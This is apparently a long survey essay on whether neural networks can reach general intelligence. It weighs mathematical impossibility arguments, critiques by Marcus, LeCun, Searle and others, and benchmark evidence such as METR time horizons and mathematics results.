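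Critics used to say that such a mechanism was too weak to produce structured thought. Rothschild argues that AI has refuted this objection, and here the inference from machines is sound. One example is enough to refute a claim that no system of a certain kind can do something, even if the example doesn't work like a person. He cites separate evidence from biology to support the claim that people learn this way. For example, dopamine signals in the brains of mammals track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as the chess program's method does.

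He limits the conclusion in three ways. Error correction is how a language model is trained, but the trained model may solve problems in a way that looks much more like reasoning than conditioning. The learning also happens in designs, such as the transformer, that are far more elaborate than anything the associationists imagined. Finally, a single way of learning doesn't imply a blank slate. Babies may be born with specific expectations about numbers, objects or other people's aims, and still refine them by the same kind of error correction they use for everything else.

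## Can mathematics settle whether a network can match human intelligence?

A mathematical proof about every network or every learning method would also apply to machines that nobody has built, so it could settle more than any single working network can. The best-known positive results support line 2 of the argument for AGI, the claim that a big enough network with the right weights can do whatever the brain's network does. But some critics claim to have shown that AGI is mathematically impossible, or that no machine could learn to be like us in a realistic amount of time.

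### Approximating any continuous function

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. This is the universal approximation theorem. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay arguing that AGI is impossible, state a general version. Take any continuous function f that turns one list of numbers into another, restrict its inputs to a closed and bounded region K, and choose a tolerance ε greater than 0. Then there is a network

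g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in K. A and C are tables of weights into and out of the hidden layer, b holds the hidden units' biases, and σ is the function that each hidden unit applies. Any continuous σ will do unless it is a polynomial, such as s² + 1. With a polynomial, the network could only produce other polynomials of the same degree or lower, however many units it had.

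A network can compute x² for x between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 0.05, using nine hidden threshold units and an output unit with a bias of 0.05. The first hidden unit switches on at x = 0.316, where x² reaches 0.1, the next at x = 0.447, where x² reaches 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. Each adds 0.1 to the output. The resulting staircase stays within 0.05 of the curve, and steep smooth units would work nearly as well as thresholds.

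At x = 2 the right answer is 4, but this network outputs 0.95 because all nine units are already on. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only inputs inside K. A network can therefore be accurate within the range of its training data and very inaccurate just outside it.

The theorem also puts no limit on the number of hidden units. Halving the error in the example takes only 19 units instead of nine. But if we divide every input into ten levels and treat each combination separately, two inputs have 100 combinations and 100 inputs have 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Networks used in practice need many fewer units because they exploit regularities in the data. The theorem doesn't establish whether human behaviour is regular enough for a network of practical size to reproduce it.

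### Simulating any computer

Thinking takes many steps, so a single pass through a fixed function may be the wrong model for it. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules, and it can run any program that an ordinary computer can. So if human thought is computation, some recurrent network can carry it out.

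The hard part is fitting a Turing machine's endless tape into a limited number of units. Siegelmann and Sontag stored the tape's symbols as the digits of a unit's activation. In a simplified version, the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1 become the number 0.1011. To add a 1 at the front, the network divides by ten and adds 0.1, which gives 0.11011. To remove the front symbol, it multiplies by ten and subtracts the first digit. Two such numbers can hold the whole tape, one for each side of the machine's current position.

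If a network stores a tape of a million symbols in a single activation, that activation must be accurate to a million digits. An ordinary 64-bit number keeps about 16, and a neuron whose activity fluctuated by 1% would keep about two. With limited precision, designs that seem equally powerful in theory can also differ in what they can do. In 2018 Gail Weiss and colleagues showed that one popular recurrent design can keep count of the symbols in a long string, while a similar one can't.

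A network's limited memory is a smaller problem than it sounds. Laptops have limited memory too, so they aren't strictly Turing machines either, and people don't consider this a serious defect. A network can also store information outside its activations. For example, a language model that writes out its working and reads it back doesn't have to encode everything in the digits of one number.

### From existence to training

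Neither theorem gives a method for finding the weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a tiny network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit, like the one that computes "exclusive or". They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights classifies every example in a labelled list correctly. Checking a proposed set of weights is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that decides, for every list, whether such weights exist. A fast method would also solve thousands of other problems for which researchers have sought one for decades.

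A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it has no fast method. Most believe that NP-complete problems are intractable, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

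Blum and Rivest's result is about the worst case. Some lists of examples are hard to fit, but as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* points out, the lists engineers care about may not be among them. Engineers also accept some errors, and they can use far more than two hidden units.

Many objections to language models are also about training. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) translates several of them into computer science terms. A few concern what a system can represent. For instance, a program that chooses each word by looking only at the last few can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, however it is trained. But critics who complain that language models lack a model of the world doubt that training on text will produce one. They rarely argue that a network couldn't contain one, and universal approximation suggests that it could. They are therefore disputing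 line 4 of the argument for AGI, the claim that present methods will find suitable weights.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, think the trouble goes deeper than training. They defended this view in a book in 2022, and their essay answers its critics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
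2. Mathematical models can capture complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

A complex system, in their sense, has interdependent parts, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently depending on context, and has no fixed space of possible states. They are materialists, so their argument doesn't involve a soul.

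Their formal support comes from ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. The physicist Ole Peters describes a gamble that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses keeps 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money over two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

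Training a machine-learning model reduces its average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees a similar error on future examples only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic.

A non-ergodic process can still be predictable. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and writes down the result of that toss every day for ever. Any one run is all heads or all tails, while the average over many runs is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who has seen the first day's entry can predict all the others. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a simple case, and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. Their argument then depends on how much regularity human life lacks, which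 a definition of ergodicity can't establish.

A network may also succeed without a guarantee that it will. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But people also have only past experience to draw on, whether their own or their ancestors'. So at least one physical system uses old situations to cope with new ones, and we need a further reason to think that a network couldn't.

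### Does a machine have to model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole human system to be working. They point to intoxication and psychiatric illness, in which a partial fault does a lot of damage. These cases show that a brain needs its parts, but they leave open whether something else could do the same job.

AGI also does not require a model that predicts what a particular person would do. A new accountant can do her predecessor's job well without being able to guess what he would have said in a meeting. Step 4 of the argument is therefore compatible with AGI, unless matching human performance means reproducing human behaviour in detail.

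Some of their opponents do want to reproduce the brain, and they appeal to physics to argue that it's possible. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A classical computer can't meet Deutsch's strict standard for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer can simulate the brain.

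Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture, and that a simulation needs the right equations and starting state. For a brain, these would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ particles and the surroundings with which they constantly interact. Nobody could measure all this, so the reply is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle. But Chalmers's emulation argument requires only enough detail to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour.

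They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment. But every person also lives through only one course of events and can't predict an open environment. A machine that reproduced one course of one person's mental life would be about as intelligent as that person, which is all that AGI requires.

These answers also weaken the original claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. The claimed difficulty is now that nobody will be able to obtain the necessary model, which is a forecast about science and engineering that could be right but isn't a mathematical result.

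Their reply to the universal approximation theorem is stronger. They point out that the theorem doesn't show that training will succeed, and that it applies to a fixed function on a bounded region. They also doubt that human behaviour is a stable function, since the same remark can get a different response on a different day. Engineers can partly address this by including the history in the input, as a language model does with the earlier part of a conversation. But no two long histories are the same, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and whether it can is again a question about learning.

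Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising test scores. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory, which inflates their scores, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct programs, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test doesn't show that the ability is missing.

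They do predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. Nearly every long prompt is a new sequence, and even GPT-2 wrote mostly grammatical sentences with structures it had never seen. They may have a deeper kind of novelty in mind, but then they need to specify it before the results come in.

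### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They argue that such a program is difficult to find.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine by training it on examples. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples come from a distribution D and contain no errors or irrelevant details. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

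A string of n binary digits describes each situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones for situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The method doesn't have to find such a program every time, and its chance of success may shrink in the same way.

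Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To show that it is intractable, they link it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, we get binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to work out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions of the same kind as P ≠ NP, even though the wide gap between the two possibilities makes it look easy.

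Now suppose that some fast method M could solve AI-by-Learning. We could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
2. Run M on a sample to obtain a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that the labels are predictable. Otherwise, answer that they aren't.

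This would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is no such method, M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building the abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because anyone who could quickly build and join the parts would have a fast method for building the whole.

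### Whose behaviour is it?

The weak point is the procedure's first step, which gives M strings with arbitrary labels even though M is a method for learning from human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method might learn well from people and still fail on those strings. The proof works only if D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. In that case it shows that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

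Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable too, but networks have done it successfully since 2012. By the same reasoning, even learning to tell dark images from bright ones would be intractable.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely type random strings of letters. The proof's condition on D doesn't exclude illegal moves or random strings, and it also allows labels produced by cryptographic functions, which are designed so that nobody can work out the rule from the outputs.

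A defender of the proof might say that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, including a cryptographic one, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms. He also notes that if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data omit them, the problem may become artificial, like predicting coded messages without seeing the secret key.

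A repaired proof would also have to account for the learner's structure. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same feature detectors to every part of a picture, which gives them an advantage in learning from natural images. Perhaps no learner could have a comparable advantage in learning human behaviour, but nobody has proved that. Guerzhoy hasn't proved the opposite either, and doesn't claim to.

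This objection succeeds. It also rebuts van Rooij and colleagues' claim that, because their assumptions are generous, the real problem is at least as hard as the one they analyse. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to learn from any distribution could make it much harder.

Children are another reason to doubt that the proof applies to people. A child learns to behave like a person within a few years, from a limited number of examples. Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one that starts with everything in a newborn's brain, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that what brains do is computation. If the proof showed that human behaviour is unlearnable, it would also show that children can't learn it. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that intractability appears only as situations grow more complex without limit, while a child meets situations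 of limited complexity. But a machine that had to match an adult would also meet only situations of limited complexity.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the proof, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. In his survey of sceptical arguments from the same year, Guerzhoy goes further, starting from the fact that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If producing them is an intractable problem, he argues, then either P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is open to his own objection that a general problem can be intractable while particular cases of it are easy, since evolution had to solve only one case.

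Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they attack the claim that AGI is inevitable. Knowing that a suitable program exists doesn't show that anyone will find it, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Intractability results usually describe how hard it is to solve every case of a problem as it grows without limit. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, concludes that these results put no practical bound on what AI or people can do. That goes a little too far, since modern cryptography relies on problems that are hard in practice, but chess shows why it is mostly right. The time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Computers still beat every human player, because they only have to play on one size of board and don't have to play perfectly.

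To discover proofs, neither mathematicians nor machines need a method that works for every statement. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) nonetheless treats the complexity of the general problem, deciding which statements have proofs, as an accurate measure of how hard it is to discover them, and by that measure the prospects for machines look poor. But AI systems now produce proofs and help people find them, as *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, acknowledges. According to the post, AI and other advances in computing are delivering most of the benefits we would expect if P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

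That is roughly what we should expect if learning methods succeed by exploiting patterns, because a good code leaves no pattern to exploit. Human behaviour clearly has many patterns, or people couldn't learn from one another. To prove that a particular kind of network can't learn enough of them, a mathematician would need precise descriptions of both human behaviour and what the network can easily learn, and nobody currently has either.

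## Do today's networks lack something that general intelligence needs?

No theorem rules out a network with general intelligence, so a sceptic has to say what today's networks lack. Many researchers think they lack something. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, contrasts such doubts with the confidence of company leaders like Sam Altman of OpenAI. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes a *New York Times* report in which Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, says that today's technology "is not sufficient to get there".

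The survey predates the systems of 2026. Its question was about scaling, so a respondent could doubt that bigger models would be enough and still expect a redesigned network to succeed. A few scholars think nothing is missing. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four researchers there think current language models are already AGI.

People who think today's networks lack something disagree about what it is. Some say networks have the wrong internal organisation, and others say networks need built-in symbols or a model of the world. A third group points out that networks stop learning when training ends, and a fourth points out that they have no body and nothing at stake.

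### Too modular, or not modular enough?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor described a module as a part of the mind that handles one kind of input and cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. Optical illusions are the usual example. Two equal lines look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the measurement. Fodor thought only fairly low-level systems, such as those for perception and language, were modular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers have used a looser definition to argue that the whole mind is modular.

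In a 2025 article in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, Liu and Ye used these theories to argue that present networks will not lead to AGI. Their argument, which OwnYourAI's *Artificial neural network and the prospect of AGI* summarises, runs roughly as follows:

1. The human mind is not a Fodorian module. Either it consists of the looser kind of module, which can share parts and information, or it is not modular throughout.
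2. Every leading type of artificial network is a Fodorian module.
3. A machine built from one or more of these networks is therefore organised very differently from a human mind.
4. Therefore we should not expect it to achieve general intelligence.

The second step is doubtful. One language model can draft a contract, translate Finnish and repair a program, so it handles one kind of input only if all text counts as one kind. By that standard a brain also handles only one kind, nerve impulses. Liu and Ye are right that a trained network has only its input and its weights to work with, but the same is true of a brain, which has only its senses and what it has stored. In Fodor's example, the person knows the measurement but their visual system can't use it. When a language model is the whole system, there is no other part whose information it can't reach, and it can use the measurement if someone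 types it into the prompt.

The fourth step infers that a machine won't be intelligent because it differs from a brain. That inference is no safer than the one Yudkowsky criticised, that a machine will be intelligent because it resembles a brain.

Other critics think networks are not modular enough. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) compares language models with a "standard model" of the mind, which has distinct components for perception and movement, working memory, long-term memory for facts, and long-term memory for skills. Each component handles information in its own way, though many brain regions contribute to each. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness and Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) proposes a machine made of many specialised processors that share information through a common workspace. It also considers the possibility that modules might emerge inside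 a large network during training, so that deep learning alone could be enough, but calls this doubtful.

Developers have made their systems more modular, mostly to save money. Many language models are a "mixture of experts", in which only a few of many smaller networks work on each piece of text. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* says the main advantage is that these models are cheaper to train and run, and notes that it is unclear how the supposed 16 experts in one of OpenAI's models divide the work. Language models can also use outside tools, such as a search engine. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts any deep network as modular because it consists of stacked layers.

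Networks can be too modular by one definition, not modular enough by another and modular by construction by a third, so it is more useful to ask what a differently organised system could do that present ones can't. The standard model suggests that it could add to its own long-term memory while it works. A language model can't do this, although its prompt serves as a working memory.

### Marcus and the odd numbers

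Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who once studied under Pinker, has argued since the 1990s that networks need built-in machinery for symbols. In his best example, a network is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which end in 0. It learns to turn 1010 into 1010 and 0110 into 0110. When given 1111, it tends to answer 1110, while people who see the same examples answer 1111.

The learning rule explains the mistake. In a network with one layer of weights, error correction changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights from it keep their starting values, and the last output unit learns to produce 0 every time. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help the network copy the last, because each output digit has its own weights.

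One solution is to use the same weight for every digit, so that whatever the network learns from the first digit also applies to the last. Transformers share weights across all positions in a text, which is one reason they can copy a familiar word into a place where it never appeared in training. Marcus can reply that sharing weights builds in part of what he asked for, an operation that applies to any value a variable might take. He would be right, but sharing weights builds in much less than the rules and structured knowledge he has recommended since.

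Marcus favours hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic programs. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) makes the usual case for them, that symbolic AI is precise but inflexible, while networks find patterns well but are hard to interpret. Some of AI's best-known successes were hybrids. The program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used a network to pick out promising moves and a conventional search to explore where they led (Sublime, *The AI Race*, 2024).

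Results in mathematics have since allowed a fairly direct comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind gave the International Mathematical Olympiad problems to two systems that combined networks with formal proof software. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI, working in ordinary language without proof software, each scored 35, enough for gold. This shows that a task that seemed to need a symbolic component could be done without one. It doesn't show that hybrids are worse, because the two contests had different problems and the later models had much more training.

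Hybrids are still common, since language models now routinely write and run programs to check their work. Marcus has presented this as a vindication. But a person's use of a calculator doesn't show that the brain needs one built in. Similarly, if a network can learn when to use a symbolic tool and how to interpret the result, engineers may not have to build symbols into the network.

### LeCun and models of the world

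Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks that language models are the wrong kind of network. In September 2026, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported his view that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). He left Meta to start a company that works on an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

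One of his arguments is about the amount of information in text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person over a hundred thousand years to read but is only a fifth of the visual data a young child receives. LeCun concludes that most of what we know about the world comes from watching it and acting in it. But children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up to reason and talk as well as anyone else, so the number of bytes can't matter very much. They do touch and move things, so their example doesn't refute his point about acting in the world.

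LeCun's proposed replacement learns from video by turning one part into a pattern of activations and predicting the pattern for another part. Because it predicts patterns rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A machine could then choose between actions by predicting the result of each. In 2025 Meta trained a model of this kind on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model could then direct robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

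This is a modest skill, but the model is a neural network trained by backpropagation. If LeCun is right, the thing missing from language models is available to other networks, and connectionists have nothing to fear from his criticism. (Liu and Ye also count his design as a Fodorian module, so the two objections pull in different directions.)

Language models may also form some models of the world without anyone designing them to. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered those activations to represent a different position, the network chose moves that were legal in the new position. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a less accurate model in a transformer trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid routes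 almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network can evidently learn to navigate quite well with an inaccurate map, and ordinary test scores may not reveal the errors.

### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

LeCun has also argued that language models must fail at long tasks because they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still on course is then

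(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never is.

The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. A programmer who types a wrong line can run the program, see it fail and correct it, and so can a language model with the right tools. How often this works is an empirical question. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time. The first two figures below are from METR (January 2026), *Time Horizon 1.1*, the third is from Anthropic (June 2026), *When AI builds itself*, and the last is from METR (May 2026), *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

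| Model | Date | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

If LeCun's formula held for these tasks, and the number of steps were proportional to the time a person needs, then the increase from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours would mean that the error rate per step fell by a factor of about 200 in three years. Whether models make fewer mistakes or repair more of them, errors have not imposed the fixed limit that the argument suggests.

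The measurements have limits. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Completing a task half the time is also well short of what an employer would expect. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, unlike much of what people do at work.

Research, for example, has no clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that the main difficulty is no longer carrying out a long series of steps and may now be judging which steps are worth taking.

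### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at the job by doing it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it will be no better at an office's work after a year than on the first day, unless someone gives it notes. Sublime includes long-term memory among the requirements for AGI, by which he means remembering earlier problems and attempted solutions, so as not to repeat mistakes, as well as facts from training.

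The obvious remedy is to keep training, but new learning tends to overwrite old. Psychologists found this in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. It follows from distributed storage, and two weights are enough to show it. Take a network whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 0:

- **First lesson.** The input (1, 1) should give 1. Training raises both weights equally, and stops at 0.5 and 0.5.
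- **Second lesson.** The input (1, 0) should give 0. Only w₁ affects this output, so training lowers it to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5.
- **Result.** The input (1, 1) now gives 0.5, so the network has half forgotten the first lesson.

The weights 0 and 1 would satisfy both lessons, and the network would have found them if the two examples had alternated. Developers therefore mix old material with new, which works but is slow and expensive. In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that brains do something similar. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually among older ones. Since brains keep learning for decades, the problem must lie in how developers currently build and use networks, and not be unavoidable in networks generally.

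Developers mostly work around it by giving models longer prompts and letting them keep written notes. Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, argued in a 2025 essay that this was inadequate. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next student written instructions on what went wrong. No instructions would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The analogy is persuasive for physical skills, but much office knowledge, such as which client dislikes phone calls, does fit in a note.

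### Can speed make up for slow learning?

In October 2025 a sceptic on an online forum argued that AGI was not close, mainly because AI systems learn too slowly, and put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. The sceptic defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, and that needs no more examples than a person does. The sceptic believed that only such a system could automate all human labour, because new situations come up all the time.

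A commenter replied that this standard was too high, because AI systems are so much faster and cheaper than people that they can make up for being worse learners. For instance, they could read every published medical trial and rank the treatments for each disease.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the 2016 Go program, became the strongest Go player in the world even though it learned very inefficiently by human standards. By Sublime's count, it played 196 million games against itself. At two hours a game, that is about 45,000 years of human play, which the program completed in about 40 days. This was possible because a computer can play Go against itself rapidly and always knows who won, whereas nobody can repeat a company merger millions of times. Sublime also describes AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. It beat professionals, but at first it could play only one of the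 game's three sides and only on maps it knew, while human beginners can cope with a new map at once.

The sceptic made the same point with self-driving cars, arguing that if AI can't fully automate a routine task like driving, it will hardly automate science or journalism. The commenter cited crash data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, which suggested that its cars were safer than human drivers. The sceptic replied that a parked car is safe too, and that Waymo operates only in selected areas with people on call. Both have a point, because Waymo's cars do useful work without learning as people do, but only in areas the company has prepared.

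Several of the sceptic's more specific expectations have failed. One was that models would not improve quickly at long, independent tasks, because there was no collection of examples of such tasks comparable to the internet. But the length of task that models could complete more than tripled within six months of GPT-5's release.

Another concerned mathematics. The sceptic said that language models only helped mathematicians search the literature, and that a model would count as having a new idea if it could read the literature and come up with new proofs. The commenter offered to bet that something like this would happen within two years. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored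 97.6%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the set's makers corrected it in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't account for most of the difference.

Neural networks now seem to have produced new proofs as well as correct answers. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have barely begun to read them. Even a Lean proof shows only that the argument is valid, so experts still have to judge whether the results are new and interesting. If even a few dozen are, the commenter has won the bet a year before the deadline.

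This breaks the link the sceptic drew between learning from few examples and coming up with something new, because OpenAI's models, as far as anyone outside the company knows, still learn far less efficiently than people. But mathematics, like Go, allows unlimited practice with automatic checking, so this doesn't break the link for every kind of work. The commenter's reply is weakest for work where each example takes months and nobody agrees on how to score it.

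Another commenter agreed that language models would never become AGI, but thought the sceptic's estimate was far too low. In 2018, only a handful of papers described the approach behind today's language models, and seven years later the models could answer doctoral exam questions. A method for continual learning might also exist now in only a few obscure papers. If AGI needs a new idea, how soon it arrives depends on how long that idea takes to find and develop. Nobody knows how long that will be, although people who say a new idea is needed often conclude that AGI is far away.

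### Bodies, life and meaning

The last objection is that machines don't understand anything, however well they perform. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he produces good answers in Chinese by following the rules for matching and copying the characters. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since the man runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

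Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the idea to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands chat through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander says a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be unable to help, because it had learned only the form of language and not what words refer to. They put a similar request to GPT-2, and its replies were useless.

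This argument has failed as a prediction about behaviour. Current language models give sensible advice about bears, and many of them now learn from images as well as text. Bender and Koller can still maintain that the advice means nothing to the machine, because they define meaning as a link between words and something outside language. But the advice would protect the islander equally well whether or not it meant anything to the machine.

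The usual reply to Searle is to put the program in a robot, so that cameras and limbs connect its symbols to things. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Searle's answer that the cameras would only supply more symbols. They adopt Alexander Lerchner's analysis of a robot into three stages: sensors turn light and pressure into numbers, a program calculates with the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. The program deals only with numbers, so in their view it is as cut off from the world as the man in Searle's room.

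An eye also turns light into electrical signals, and the visual cortex receives only signals. If this conversion cut a system off from the world, it would cut people off too. Bishop and Nasuto therefore need another difference between brains and robots, and they find it in metabolism. A living thing must continually rebuild itself or die, so hunger and pain matter to it. Engineers supply a robot's parts and goals, and nothing that happens is good or bad for the robot itself.

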